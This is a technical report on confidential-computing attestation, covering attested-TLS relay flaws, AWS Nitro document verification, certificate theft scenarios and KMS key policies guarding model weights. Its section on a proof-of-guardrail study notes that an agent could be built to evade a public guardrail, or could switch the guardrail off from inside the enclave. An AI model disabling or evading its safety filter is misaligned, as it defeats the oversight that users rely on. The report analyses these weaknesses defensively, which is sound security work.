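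*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyzes RA-TLS and a similar draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. In both, the server sends attestation evidence instead of an ordinary certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a protected environment. If the attacker has compromised even one such machine, every user of the software is at risk.

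Relay attacks, in which the client accepts evidence from one machine while its data goes to another, remain possible even after a fix for diversion. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks.

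All seven failed. Four of them, including the server's public key combined with a nonce, didn't tie the evidence to any of the connection's secrets. The other three tied it to the secret from the initial key exchange, but not to the keys that later encrypt the handshake or the application's data. The researchers' own proposal tied it to the handshake key, but not to the keys that encrypt the application's data. They doubt that attestation during the handshake can ever cover that data without extra assumptions, and recommend attesting after the handshake.

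The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. It affects products including Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing, which SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes as a system for WhatsApp.

The risk depends on what the attacker already has. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* describes an attacker who has extracted the server's short-lived private key, perhaps through a side channel or physical access. Sardar and colleagues stress that the attack works without physical access, which is consistent with this account because the key could leak through a side channel, but a leaked private key is still a strong assumption.

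The assumption probably also explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. *TEE Anchor* (2026) rates designs as robust against relays if they put the server's certificate in the evidence, and as weak if they include only a nonce. An attacker can use a certificate copied from another machine if they have the private key, but not otherwise.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026), Steve Van Lare argues that the flaw lies in one way of binding attestation to a connection, not in the hardware's root of trust. He has an interest in this conclusion, since his company, Anjuna, sells confidential computing software and he says its design avoids the flaw. But he seems to be right, because the attacks use genuine evidence and don't forge any signatures.

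It would be wrong to cite the CVE as a known vulnerability in Nitro Enclaves, because none of this research studied Nitro. Neither protocol in the diversion paper is a Nitro design, and Sardar and colleagues' list of vulnerable products includes no Nitro deployment. Cocos AI, for example, runs on protected virtual machines from AMD or Intel, according to Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina in *TLS and TEEs*.

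The reasoning still partly applies. A Nitro service that puts only a nonce and a fingerprint of its TLS key in the document uses much the same binding as one of the seven methods that failed, so it would probably be open to relays if the private key leaked. A customer operator should find it hard to extract the key because, unlike AWS, they have no physical access to the server and would need a side channel or a bug in the enclave's program.

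If an enclave image is public, anyone can start it in their own AWS account and get the same PCR0. A user diverted to an attacker's copy would still reach the right code, but that code might take settings, such as where to store results, from its parent instance, which the attacker would control.

IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) recommends binding evidence to the identifier that the infrastructure provider gives a machine. Nitro partly supports this through PCR4, the register for the parent's instance ID, though PCR3 is easier to maintain. Most clients ignore both registers. The same draft says that attestation should supplement ordinary authentication rather than replace it, so a client should also check the server's normal certificate.

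### Signing an AI agent's answers

An attestation document can also cover a single message, which makes it much less important where the connection ends. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied this to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans, uses tools and replies to people. A user can't see whether an agent's developer runs the advertised guardrail, a filter that checks what the agent reads and writes, and the developer wants to keep the agent's prompts private.

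Their solution puts the guardrail and a wrapper program in an enclave image that anyone can inspect. The developer loads the private agent after the enclave has started, so the measurements don't cover it. In the experiments the agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program, and its only route to a language model was a proxy inside the enclave. The proxy applied the guardrail to every input, tool call and output. For each answer the wrapper computes

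```
d = Hash(x, r)
```

where x is the user's message and r is the response, and requests an attestation document that contains d. The user recomputes d from the conversation, compares the measurement with one calculated from the public code, and verifies Amazon's signature.

The researchers changed the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the document 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification caught every change. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch these changes, so the result mainly indicates that the implementation has no obvious mistakes.

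They measured the delay on an `m5.xlarge` instance, with GPT-5.1 as the agent's model. The guardrails were Llama Guard 3, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks facts by searching the web.

| Task | Without enclave | With enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Response, ToxicChat questions | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
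| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Response, FacTool-KBQA questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Generating a document took another 98 ms and verifying it took 5 ms. Jin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to encryption and to the proxies that carry the enclave's traffic. They report an average overhead of 34%, which matches the first two rows, but all four rows average 30%. These percentages are rough because the times varied a lot (2,828 ± 1,663 ms in one case) and the model calls went to outside services over the internet.

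The instance cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary server that could otherwise run the agent, or about $140 a month compared with $8. The larger machine was necessary because an enclave needs its whole system in memory.

Jin and colleagues warn that proof of a guardrail does not prove safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and the rest could have gone out with a valid proof. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. Worse, an agent that can run commands inside the enclave might switch the guardrail off. The paper suggests letting developers load only prompts, not executable code.

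The document also provides little evidence about what happens outside the enclave. Llama Guard 3 and the agent's model both ran on an outside service. The user can check from the measured code that the wrapper sent its request to the right address, but has to trust the service to run the named model.

The hash, as described, includes no nonce from the user, so a developer could reuse an old answer to the same question, and only a timestamp check would reveal its age. A developer could also ask the agent the same question 20 times and pass on the most convenient answer with its valid proof.

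The researchers' version for the messaging service Telegram goes further and leaves out the user's message, so the hash covers only the response. A reply such as "No, that isn't safe" could then appear with a valid proof under a question that nobody asked the agent. In the sample conversation, the agent's short summary of its proof gives only PCR2, which doesn't cover the kernel or the start-up program. A careful user would request the full document, which the bot sends as 6,484 characters of text, and check PCR0 as well.

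## Checking the signature and the certificate chain to Amazon's root

The relying party cannot rely on the values in an attestation document until it has confirmed that a Nitro hypervisor signed them. KMS does this check itself. If the model company runs its own key server, it has to write the check or choose a library that does it. The document contains nearly everything the check needs, including the certificates, but the company must already have Amazon's root certificate and not simply accept it from the document.

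### The steps in order

The hypervisor returns the document in a COSE_Sign1 structure, a standard wrapper for data with a single signature. The structure is an array of four items: a protected header that identifies the signature algorithm, an unprotected header that Nitro leaves empty, the payload (the attestation document) and the signature. The structure is about 5 KiB if the program in the enclave supplies none of the optional fields.

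The user guide and the more detailed format description, both from AWS, together give this procedure:

1. Decode the CBOR and map it to the four items of COSE_Sign1.
2. Confirm that the protected header specifies algorithm −35, which is an ECDSA signature on the P-384 elliptic curve over a SHA-384 hash.
3. Decode the payload. Confirm that the six mandatory fields are present and that every field has the right type and size.
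4. Rebuild the certificate chain. The `cabundle` field starts with the root and works down, and the leaf is in the separate `certificate` field.
5. Confirm that the current date falls within the validity period of every certificate, including the root.
6. Check each certificate's signature with the public key of the one above it, then check path lengths and key usage.
7. Compare the root with a pinned copy.
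8. Verify the document's signature with the public key in the leaf.
9. Compare the registers with the expected values, then check the nonce and anything else the protocol relies on.

The relying party should reject the document if any step fails. The first eight steps show that the document is genuine, but anyone with an AWS account can start an enclave and get a document that passes them. Only the ninth step shows whether the enclave is running the right software.

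In the first step, the verifier may find a tag, the number 18, in front of the array. AWS's user guide shows the tag, but real documents didn't have it when Gonzalez worked through one byte by byte in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*. He warned that AWS might add it later, so a verifier should accept both forms.

### Which bytes the signature covers

The signature doesn't cover the file as it arrives. The verifier has to build a second CBOR array from parts of the first and hash that. For a payload of n bytes, the new array is n + 21 bytes long:

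```
84                        array of four items
6A 5369676E617475726531   the text "Signature1"
44 A1013822               the protected header
40                        an empty byte string
59 xx xx                  the payload's length, in two bytes
...                       the payload, exactly as received
```

The empty byte string is a field for extra data, which some protocols add but Nitro doesn't. The tag and the unprotected header aren't in the signed array, so anyone can change them without invalidating the signature, and a program shouldn't act on their contents.

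The payload has to go into the signature check unchanged. CBOR often allows several encodings of the same data, so a program that decodes the payload and re-encodes it may produce different bytes, and a genuine signature will then fail verification.

The signature is 96 bytes long and consists of two 48-byte numbers, r and s. Let e be the SHA-384 hash of the array above, Q the leaf's public key, G the standard starting point on the curve, and n (now a different n) the number of points that G generates. The verifier confirms that r and s lie between 1 and n − 1 and then computes

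```
w = 1/s mod n
X = (e·w)G + (r·w)Q
```

It accepts the signature if the x-coordinate of the point X equals r, modulo n.

If someone replaces s with n − s, X becomes its mirror image on the curve, which has the same x-coordinate. The altered signature therefore also passes, and anyone can make it without the private key. *Solidity AWS Nitro Attestation validator* documents an open-source verifier for blockchains that accepts both forms, because AWS doesn't restrict its signatures to the smaller value of s. The guide warns developers never to use a signature to recognize a document they have already seen. If a server stored the hash of each complete document to prevent replays, it would accept the same document again with s replaced by n − s. Checking the nonce avoids this, because the nonce is in the payload, which stays the same when s changes.

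### Amazon's certificate authority

The root certificate is valid for 30 years, and its private key belongs to AWS Private CA, Amazon's service for running certificate authorities. AWS (2024) says the service keeps private keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that AWS manages. AWS's user guide prints the root certificate's full fingerprint, which begins 64:1A:03:21, ends 8F:79:BB:5B, and is 32 bytes long, the length of a SHA-256 hash.

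Below the root, a typical chain has three intermediate certificates and a leaf.

| Certificate | What it stands for | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Amazon's attestation authority as a whole | 30 years |
| First intermediate | An AWS region | 20 days |
| Second intermediate | A zone within the region | 6 days |
| Third intermediate | An instance | 1 day |
| Leaf | The Nitro module that signs the document | 3 hours |

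Gonzalez, who works for AWS, confirms that the leaf certificate lasts three hours. The figures for the intermediates come from developers outside Amazon, who work on Base, a blockchain that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started. Base has to verify Nitro documents before it adds its enclaves' signing keys to a public register. One developer, leopoldjoy (2026), listed the lifetimes in *feat(nitro-verifier): add expiry-aware intermediate certificate caching*, and another, leanthebean (2026), named the levels in *Add hinted P-384 Nitro attestation verification for Fusaka*. AWS could presumably change these lifetimes without notice, so a verifier should read the dates in each certificate rather than assume them.

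The path length in a certificate limits how many other certificate authorities can come between it and the leaf. In the chain above, the limit must be at least three for the root, two for the regional certificate, one for the zonal certificate and zero for the instance certificate. A certificate that states no limit allows any number. The key-usage field must allow the root and intermediates to sign certificates, and the leaf to make ordinary signatures. AWS also asks for the root's limit to be at least the "chain size", which read literally is stricter than the general standard for certificates. AWS probably meant the standard's rule, which ordinary certificate libraries apply.

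Names are a poor basis for any of these checks because anyone can create a self-signed certificate with the root's name, `aws.nitro-enclaves`. The names in real certificates are also inconsistent. According to the verification library *nitro-attest* (yawn, 2025), they give the state as "WA" at the upper levels and "Washington" from the instance level down.

The relying party should therefore pin the root certificate or its fingerprint. Trail of Bits advises getting the root from a trusted source and checking its hash. AWS offers the root as a zip file and publishes a separate hash for the zip, which begins 8cf60e2b, so a developer has to avoid confusing that hash with the certificate's fingerprint. Comparing copies from several places would catch a tampered download or a single compromised website, but it wouldn't provide assurance independent of Amazon, because all the copies originate there.

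Certificate Transparency gives web browsers some independent evidence about certificates through public logs, where outsiders can look for certificates that an authority should not have issued. AWS's procedure has no step for checking a log entry, and AWS doesn't appear to publish the certificates it issues for Nitro. If someone obtained an extra intermediate certificate, probably only the relying parties who received documents signed under it would have a chance to notice. They can at least save the full chain with every decision, which takes a few kilobytes each time.

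### GovCloud, China and the European Sovereign Cloud

AWS divides its regions into partitions, groups that have separate accounts and identifiers. AWS says the published root, G1, is for "the commercial AWS partitions", which include ordinary regions such as Frankfurt and Ohio. The evidence for which root the other partitions use is weaker.

The AWS documentation for China gives the same download address and fingerprint. *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*, on the European Sovereign Cloud's site, also gives them, but for NitroTPM rather than enclaves. Both pages warn that features may differ by region, and both repeat the phrase about commercial partitions, so they may be copies of the general text. G1 is the best available answer for China and the European Sovereign Cloud, but someone should confirm it on a real attestation document.

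It is even less certain which root applies in GovCloud, the partition for US government work. AWS (2021) made enclaves available there on May 5, 2021, and the statement about commercial partitions doesn't obviously cover GovCloud. AWS's format description gives `aws.nitro-enclaves` only as an example of a root's name, and `aws` is also the identifier of the commercial partition, so other partitions may well have their own roots.

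A customer can test this by starting an enclave in the partition, taking the first certificate from `cabundle` and computing its fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches G1, no further check is needed. If it doesn't, the customer should ask AWS to confirm the new fingerprint through another channel before pinning it, because a certificate taken from a document can't prove its own authenticity.

If several partitions share G1, a valid chain alone wouldn't show which partition a document came from. This could matter to the model company because Sinnet and NWCD, rather than Amazon itself, operate the two Chinese regions. PCR3 helps identify the partition because the role name that goes into it starts with the partition's identifier.

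### Why verifiers ignore revocation lists

A certificate authority can revoke a certificate before it expires by putting its serial number on a certificate revocation list (CRL). AWS tells verifiers to disable CRL checks, and the only reason it gives is that it doesn't use CRLs. Leaving the checks on can also make validation fail. Java's standard validator checks revocation by default and rejects a chain when it can't determine a certificate's revocation status, so AWS's sample code has to turn the check off explicitly.

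Certificate revocation lists (CRLs) for Nitro certificates do seem to exist. According to yawn, real Nitro certificates contain CRL addresses, and Base's software can download lists from AWS's Nitro hosts. The lists may come from AWS Private CA, which can publish CRLs for the authorities it runs. It isn't clear whether AWS would use them to announce a stolen key, since it tells everyone not to check them.

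Base's *Registrar*, the specification of the service that registers enclave keys, makes certificate revocation list (CRL) checks optional. If an operator enables them, the service downloads CRLs only from approved AWS addresses and checks whether they contain the intermediate certificates' serial numbers. If it finds a match, it records the revocation in a contract (a program on the blockchain) and rejects the chain. From then on, the contract rejects that certificate for all users.

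If the download fails, the service continues and retries later. This avoids an outage whenever an AWS web server is down, but an attacker who can block the download can also hide a revocation. A key server that guards something valuable and handles few requests might do better to refuse requests until the list is available. Private CA can also split a list into parts. According to AWS, the client must then confirm that the address inside the list matches the one in the certificate, or it may search the wrong part and miss a revocation.

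### What a stolen key would allow

An attacker who obtains a leaf's private key can sign a document with any PCR0, nonce and public key, without running an enclave, and the model company's server will send them the key to the weights. The leaf expires after at most three hours and new forgeries then fail, which limits how many relying parties the attacker can deceive. But one forged document is enough to obtain the model key, and nobody can take back the weights once the attacker has decrypted them.

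With an intermediate's key, the attacker can issue their own leaf certificates. They can give those leaves any validity dates, but a verifier that checks the whole chain will reject them once the intermediate expires. The attacker can therefore use an instance certificate's key for up to a day, a zonal certificate's key for up to six days and a regional certificate's key for up to 20 days.

These limits hold only if AWS creates a new key pair each time it issues a new intermediate. If it renewed a certificate for the same key, the thief could pick up the new certificate from any recent document and continue. AWS's validation instructions don't address this.

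A relying party that learns of the theft can put the intermediate on its own block list, but that would also shut out every legitimate enclave whose chain passes through the certificate. Blocking an instance certificate causes little disruption, whereas blocking a regional one could stop a service until AWS issues a replacement, unless the service also runs in another region.

The block list should identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number, not by a hash of the file. Certificates have the same kind of signature as documents, so an attacker can flip s in a blocked certificate and get a valid copy with a different hash. The signature covers the issuer and serial number, so the attacker can't change those.

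Verifiers on a blockchain have a strong reason to cache certificates, because verifying P-384 signatures there is expensive. In leanthebean's measurements, verifying a new chain and its document took 41.3 million gas (the unit in which the network charges for computation), against 13.8 million when the certificates had already been verified. An earlier version of Base's verifier cached intermediate certificates indefinitely, so a certificate meant to last one day could remain trusted permanently. As leopoldjoy pointed out, AWS might guard expired keys less carefully, and a thief could then have used a stolen key to forge documents. The fix, merged on April 7, 2026, stores the expiry date with each certificate.

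That left another vulnerability, according to *Production registrar's default trusted certs prefix 1 voids revokeCert*, a report posted on Immunefi, a platform that pays researchers for finding bugs. To revoke a certificate, the contract set its cache entry to zero, which was also the value for a certificate it had never seen. The next routine registration through that certificate verified it again and put it back in the cache. Routine use could therefore undo an operator's revocation of a compromised intermediate certificate, even without an attacker.

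The reporter argued for high severity, but Immunefi's title marks the report as low. Fully exploiting the bug requires one of Amazon's private keys, so the low rating seems fair, though revocation exists for cases where an attacker has such a key. Base now keeps revocations in a separate, lasting record and checks it on every use.

A stolen root key would be much worse. The root is valid for 30 years, and no higher authority can revoke it. Relying parties would have to stop accepting G1 because they couldn't tell genuine documents from forged ones. (AWS could also misuse the root deliberately, but that concerns the operator rather than the checking.) The owner of Base's contract can block the root, which halts all new registrations. But the contract's pinned root is fixed at deployment, so moving to another root would probably require a new contract. Judging by the name "G1", AWS seems to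 have allowed for a second generation. An ordinary key server should be able to replace its pinned root through an authenticated update.

Cleaning up after any of these thefts takes more than revoking the certificate. In Base's design, signing keys that enclaves registered under it earlier stay registered until the operator deregisters them. The model company would likewise need to know which key releases relied on the bad certificate, which is another reason to save the certificate chains.

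### Checking a document after its leaf has expired

Suppose a leaf certificate is valid from 10:00 to 13:00, and an enclave obtains an attestation document at noon. A verifier accepts the document at 12:05. At 15:00 the same verifier, following AWS's rule about the current date, rejects it, although the signature is still correct.

Turnkey, for example, stores an attestation document each time one of its enclaves boots, and the document contains a public key that the enclave generated. The enclave signs later results with the matching private key, and users fetch the stored document to confirm where a result came from. If an enclave stays up for a week, its boot document will be expired for nearly all of that time. In its published steps, Turnkey tells users to verify the certificate chain but doesn't specify what time to verify it against.

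A verifier can check an old document's certificates as of the document's own timestamp, but this works only if nobody has stolen the leaf's private key. The timestamp is part of the payload, so whoever holds the key can set it to any time. An attacker who obtains an expired key next year could backdate a document to the three hours when the leaf was valid, and the check would pass. Anyone who verifies old documents this way is trusting AWS to have protected or destroyed every expired key, and the three-hour limit no longer protects the verifier.

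It's safer to have independent evidence that the document existed before the leaf expired. A relying party can verify each document when it arrives and keep the result, or record the document's hash with a timestamping service that it trusts. Base's register works much like the first option, since the contract checks the chain at registration and the entry remains after the certificates expire. If the enclave is still running, it's simplest to request a new document with a new nonce.

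An earlier Base design had a milder version of the problem. It checked the chain at the document's timestamp and then accepted documents up to 60 minutes old. Cantina's security review, *Coinbase: NitroEnclaveVerifier*, noted that a document could therefore pass for up to an hour after its certificate had expired, and classed the finding as informational. A one-hour limit is easy to defend, unlike an archive check with no time limit.

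### Verifier mistakes and how they show

A mistake that makes a verifier reject genuine documents shows up in the first test, but one that makes it accept documents it should reject can go unnoticed for years, because every genuine document still passes.

AWS's own sample code, written by Gonzalez, reads the root from a local file and correctly skips the first certificate in `cabundle`, but then adds all the others to OpenSSL's store of trusted certificates. An attacker could put a self-signed certificate in second place, sign a leaf with it, and forge a document that the sample would accept. OpenSSL takes untrusted intermediates through a separate argument, which the sample leaves empty. The sample also turns off date checks, though Gonzalez says that a verifier should check for expiry.

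Some of the short extracts in the same post contain format checks that can't fail. C evaluates `==` before `|`, so a line such as `assert(att_doc_buff[0] == 4 <<5 | 4)` passes for any input. The complete program includes the parentheses that these extracts omit. Gonzalez offers the code as a starting point.

Libraries can leave gaps too. In Marlin's library, matching the root key is optional. Without it, the library still checks the document's structure and chain, but the chain could lead to anyone's root. *Nitrite*, a Go library, has a built-in root, and callers are advised to check the root's hash themselves. It also takes the current time from the caller, and a caller who passes in the document's timestamp reintroduces the backdating problem.

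| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Encoding the payload again before hashing it | Genuine documents fail the signature check |
| Giving the 96-byte signature to a library that expects the DER format | Every document fails |
| Leaving `cabundle` in its original order for a library that wants the leaf first | The library can't build the chain |
| Comparing the certificate with the zip file's hash | The real root looks false |
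| Leaving revocation checks on without supplying a CRL | The chain fails, often with an unclear error |
| Trusting any root that the document supplies | A completely forged document passes |
| Turning off date checks | Last month's document passes |
| Reading the timestamp as seconds, not milliseconds | Documents seem to come from the distant future, so a maximum-age test never rejects one |
| Skipping the register comparison | Any AWS customer's enclave passes |
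| Accepting registers that are all zeros | An enclave in debug mode passes |

Testing for the last five requires documents that should fail verification. A developer can easily get some of these by saving a document for a day, starting an unrelated enclave, or running an enclave in debug mode. A forged chain takes more work, but nitro-attest can generate one that closely imitates Amazon's certificates under a different root. A correct verifier should reject a document with this chain even though every signature in it is valid.

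## Releasing a decryption key only to an attested enclave

A company that keeps its keys in KMS doesn't have to write the certificate and signature checks itself. It attaches a key policy that lists the register values an enclave must have, and KMS compares them with the attestation document in each request. A policy that looks strict can still let other programs in the same account use the key without attestation.

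### Envelope encryption

According to AWS, keys stored in KMS never leave its hardware security modules unencrypted, so anyone encrypting data with one has to send the data to KMS. Each call accepts at most 4,096 bytes with a symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts. With a 2,048-bit RSA key, the limit can be as low as 190 bytes. AWS's *Encrypt* attributes the 4,096-byte limit to the need for fast operations on the hardware modules. At 4,096 bytes per call, encrypting a 140 GB file of model weights would take about 34 million calls.

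Envelope encryption avoids this. The owner encrypts the file with a separate key, called a data key, and uses KMS only to encrypt the data key. If D is the data key and K is the KMS key, the owner computes

```
C = Encrypt(D, file)
E = Encrypt(K, D)
```

and then stores C and E together and deletes D. A 256-bit data key is only 32 bytes long, so it fits easily into one call. Someone who steals both C and E still can't read the file without permission to use K.

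The usual cipher, AES-GCM, which also detects changes to the encrypted data, has a size limit too. It counts 16-byte blocks with a 32-bit counter, so one encryption can cover at most about 68.7 GB, the figure that AWS gives. The owner of a 140 GB file therefore has to encrypt it in at least three pieces.

In the workflow that AWS recommends, the owner creates a KMS key and calls GenerateDataKey, which returns D and E. The owner encrypts the file on their own machine, uploads C and E to storage, and then restricts the KMS key to the enclave's measurements. Until that last step, an ordinary computer needs permission to call GenerateDataKey. Trail of Bits advises withdrawing this permission after setup. Anyone who still had it could encrypt their own file with a new data key and give it to the enclave in place of the real one.

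### One Decrypt call, step by step

When the enclave starts, it has C and E but not D. AWS's *Decrypt* describes the fields of the request that gets D back. The whole exchange goes like this:

1. The program in the enclave generates a temporary RSA key pair and requests an attestation document that contains the public key.
2. It sends KMS a Decrypt request with E and the identifier of the KMS key. A field called `Recipient` holds the attestation document and the name of the algorithm for encrypting the reply.
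3. KMS verifies the document's signature and certificate chain, and rejects the document if it is more than five minutes old.
4. KMS checks that the caller has permission to use the key and that the registers in the document match the key policy.
5. A hardware module decrypts E, which gives D.
6. KMS encrypts D to the public key in the document and returns the result in a field called `CiphertextForRecipient`. The field that normally holds the plaintext is empty.
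7. The program recovers D with its private key and decrypts the file.

The enclave must sign its request with a role's credentials as well as include the attestation document. It usually gets these credentials from the parent instance, so the parent can make the same call in the same role. The register condition should block the parent's call, because the parent can't get a document with both the enclave's PCR0 and the parent's own public key.

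KMS supports only RSA with OAEP padding for the reply, so developers who use KMS can't follow Trail of Bits' general advice to avoid RSA. KMS also accepts documents only from Nitro enclaves and NitroTPM. AWS says callers can't supply their own certificate for signing a document, so someone running a protected virtual machine elsewhere can't use this feature.

Five operations accept an attestation document, according to AWS.

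| Operation | What KMS encrypts to the enclave's public key |
|---|---|
| Decrypt | The decrypted data, usually a data key |
| GenerateDataKey | A new data key |
| GenerateDataKeyPair | The private key of a new pair |
| DeriveSharedSecret | A secret computed from a private key in KMS and another party's public key |
| GenerateRandom | Random bytes |

The two operations that generate keys also return a copy encrypted under the KMS key, which the enclave can store outside and decrypt later.

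Encrypt isn't on the list, probably partly because its reply is already ciphertext and needs no further protection. As a result, no policy can restrict Encrypt to a particular enclave. The sample policy in Containment Chamber's *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal* lets an enclave encrypt parts of a secret without attestation, so it has to leave Encrypt out of the statement that blocks all other unattested calls. A parent with the same role could then encrypt data it chose under the key, and the enclave could later treat that data as its own. Trail of Bits recommends using data keys for all encryption, so that the enclave never needs to call Encrypt. KMS signing can't be restricted to a particular enclave either, but GenerateDataKeyPair lets the enclave hold the private key and sign for itself.

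### A key policy line by line

Permission to use a KMS key can come from the key policy that every KMS key has, from policies that administrators attach to users and roles in AWS's Identity and Access Management service (IAM), or from grants, which are separate permissions for a single key. AWS allows a request if at least one of these sources permits it and none denies it. IAM policies can permit access only if the key policy enables them.

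In its August 2026 study, Trail of Bits gives an example of a policy that is probably insecure. Without the JSON punctuation, and with shorter titles, it has two statements:

```
ACCOUNT
  Effect      Allow
  Principal   arn:aws:iam::599412696120:root
  Action      kms:*
  Resource    *

ENCLAVE
  Effect      Allow
  Principal   role/NitroEnclaveKMSRole
  Action      Decrypt, GenerateDataKey, GenerateDataKeyPair
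  Resource    *
  Condition   PCR0 equals 00a119d1...0ed55
```

The ENCLAVE statement works as intended. `Principal` is the role whose credentials the enclave uses, and `Action` permits three operations. In a key policy, the asterisk after `Resource` means only the key the policy is attached to. `Condition` requires a valid attestation document with the expected PCR0, so a request without a document fails. The full condition ignores case because tools may print the same hexadecimal value in upper or lower case.

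The problem is the ACCOUNT statement. Its principal ends in `root` but stands for the whole account, not just the root user, the login that comes with every AWS account. AWS's *Default key policy* explains that this principal doesn't give any particular role access, but lets the account grant access through IAM policies. `kms:*` means every KMS operation.

Suppose an administrator gave a backup program permission to decrypt with every key in the account. That program can send E to KMS without an attestation document and get D back in plaintext. The PCR0 condition doesn't stop it, because the condition applies only to the ENCLAVE statement, and a request needs to satisfy only one Allow statement.

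This mistake is easy to make because the ACCOUNT statement is the entire default policy for a key created through the KMS API. A developer who keeps the default and adds a statement for the enclave ends up with the flawed policy. AWS includes the ACCOUNT statement to reduce the risk that the owner gets locked out of the key.

Anjuna's *Updating the KMS Policy to Authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* also warns that if a key policy enables IAM policies, any IAM administrator in the account can bypass the attestation condition. The security scanner Prowler has a check, *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced*, that gives high severity to any statement allowing a sensitive operation on an enclave's key without an attestation condition.

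### Repairing the policy

Trail of Bits suggests replacing `root` with one specific user or role, or adding a statement that denies access to everyone except the root user. AWS suggests the smaller change of replacing `kms:*` with an expression that permits everything except Decrypt.

AWS's change seems too weak for this purpose. It still lets an IAM policy permit ReEncrypt, which decrypts data inside KMS and encrypts it again under a different KMS key. ReEncrypt doesn't support attestation, so a role with this permission could move E to a key that has no register condition and decrypt it there. The change also still permits PutKeyPolicy, which replaces the whole key policy. Prowler's list of sensitive operations omits ReEncrypt, so passing its check may not rule out this route.

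A stricter policy for an enclave that only needs to decrypt could look like this:

```
ADMINISTRATION
  Effect      Allow
  Principal   role/KeyAdministrator
  Action      DescribeKey, GetKeyPolicy, PutKeyPolicy,
              ScheduleKeyDeletion, CancelKeyDeletion
  Condition   recent multi-factor login

ENCLAVE
  Effect      Allow
  Principal   role/NitroEnclaveKMSRole
  Action      Decrypt
  Condition   expected PCR0, PCR1, PCR2 and PCR3

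UNATTESTED USE
  Effect      Deny
  Principal   everyone
  Action      Decrypt, DeriveSharedSecret, GenerateDataKey*, ReEncrypt*
  Condition   the request has no attested PCR0
```

The UNATTESTED USE statement is a safeguard because its denial overrides any permission from an IAM policy or a grant. It blocks ReEncrypt completely because a ReEncrypt request can't include an attestation document.

KeyAdministrator can't decrypt anything under this policy, but it can change the policy to let itself decrypt. AWS warns that key administrators can give themselves permissions this way. Requiring a second login factor makes it harder for an attacker to take over the role, and CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records policy changes. Neither stops an administrator who wants to read the data.

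AWS's sample conditions need adapting before use. One sample in *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* checks only PCR1. With that condition alone, KMS would release the key to any application whose image has the same kernel and start-up files, which are often the standard ones that come with `nitro-cli`. Another AWS sample checks seven values together, including PCR4, which depends on the parent instance's ID. An enclave using this condition would lose access to its key as soon as the owner replaced the parent instance.

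The owner should test requests that ought to fail, such as a Decrypt call from the parent instance without an attestation document, or one from an unrelated role with broad permissions. KMS has a dry-run option that checks permissions without decrypting anything.

Updating the enclave means adding the new PCR0 to the policy, waiting until the new version is running, and removing the old value. Trail of Bits warns that policy changes take time to reach all of KMS, so the old version may keep its access briefly. An enclave that already has D in memory also keeps it. Rotating the KMS key doesn't help, because KMS can still decrypt data keys that it encrypted before the rotation. If someone has stolen D, the owner has to encrypt the file again under a new data key, but this doesn't protect copies of the old C.

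### Interference by the parent instance

A correct policy keeps the parent from learning D. But the parent often controls the storage for C and E, and KMS doesn't tie an attestation document to a particular request, so the parent may be able to make the enclave accept the wrong data or use the wrong key.

One defence is an encryption context, a set of non-secret labels that the caller supplies when encrypting and must repeat exactly when decrypting. For example, a hospital might use one KMS key for two kinds of records, and label one data key `records=billing` and the other `records=clinical`. If the parent swaps the two encrypted data keys and the enclave asks for `records=clinical`, decryption fails. The enclave's own code has to choose the label, because a parent that supplies both the label and the data key can swap them together. Encryption contexts work only with symmetric KMS keys.

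The enclave should also specify which KMS key to use in a Decrypt request. The identifier is optional for symmetric keys, because KMS can find the right key from information stored with the ciphertext, but AWS recommends including it. If the enclave omits it, the parent could supply a data key encrypted under the parent's own KMS key, and then read whatever the enclave encrypts with that data key.

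Trail of Bits recommends putting the key's full Amazon Resource Name (ARN) in the enclave image, where PCR0 covers it, and comparing it with the identifier in the reply. A key alias is riskier because it can refer to different keys in different accounts or regions, and the parent chooses the credentials that determine the account.

Neither measure is enough if the parent alters messages in transit. It could change the key identifier in both the request and the reply. The signature on the request doesn't prevent this, since a parent that supplied the credentials can use them to sign the altered request. The parent could also tamper with the encrypted reply, because KMS encrypts it with AES-CBC, which doesn't detect changes.

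The remedy is again a TLS connection that the enclave opens itself. For KMS, the enclave should accept only certificates from Amazon's certificate authority. Trail of Bits considers this sufficient against a parent that alters traffic. It adds that the TLS connection most likely ends before the hardware modules, so an AWS insider could in theory interfere between that endpoint and the modules.

AWS offers a development kit in C that automatically adds the attestation document to each KMS request. Trail of Bits found vulnerabilities in it that a parent instance could use to attack the enclave, and recommends avoiding the kit. AWS's ordinary development kits also support the `Recipient` field, but the developer has to fill it in.

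### Whether the policy will stay in place

A company that owns a key can check the key's policy at any time, but its users cannot check it through attestation. For example, a company's confidential diary service might run in an enclave that stores entries encrypted under a KMS key in the company's account. A user can rebuild the image, verify an attestation document and confirm that PCR0 matches. But if the company changes the key policy the next day, it can decrypt the stored diaries without using the enclave, and later attestation documents will not show the change.

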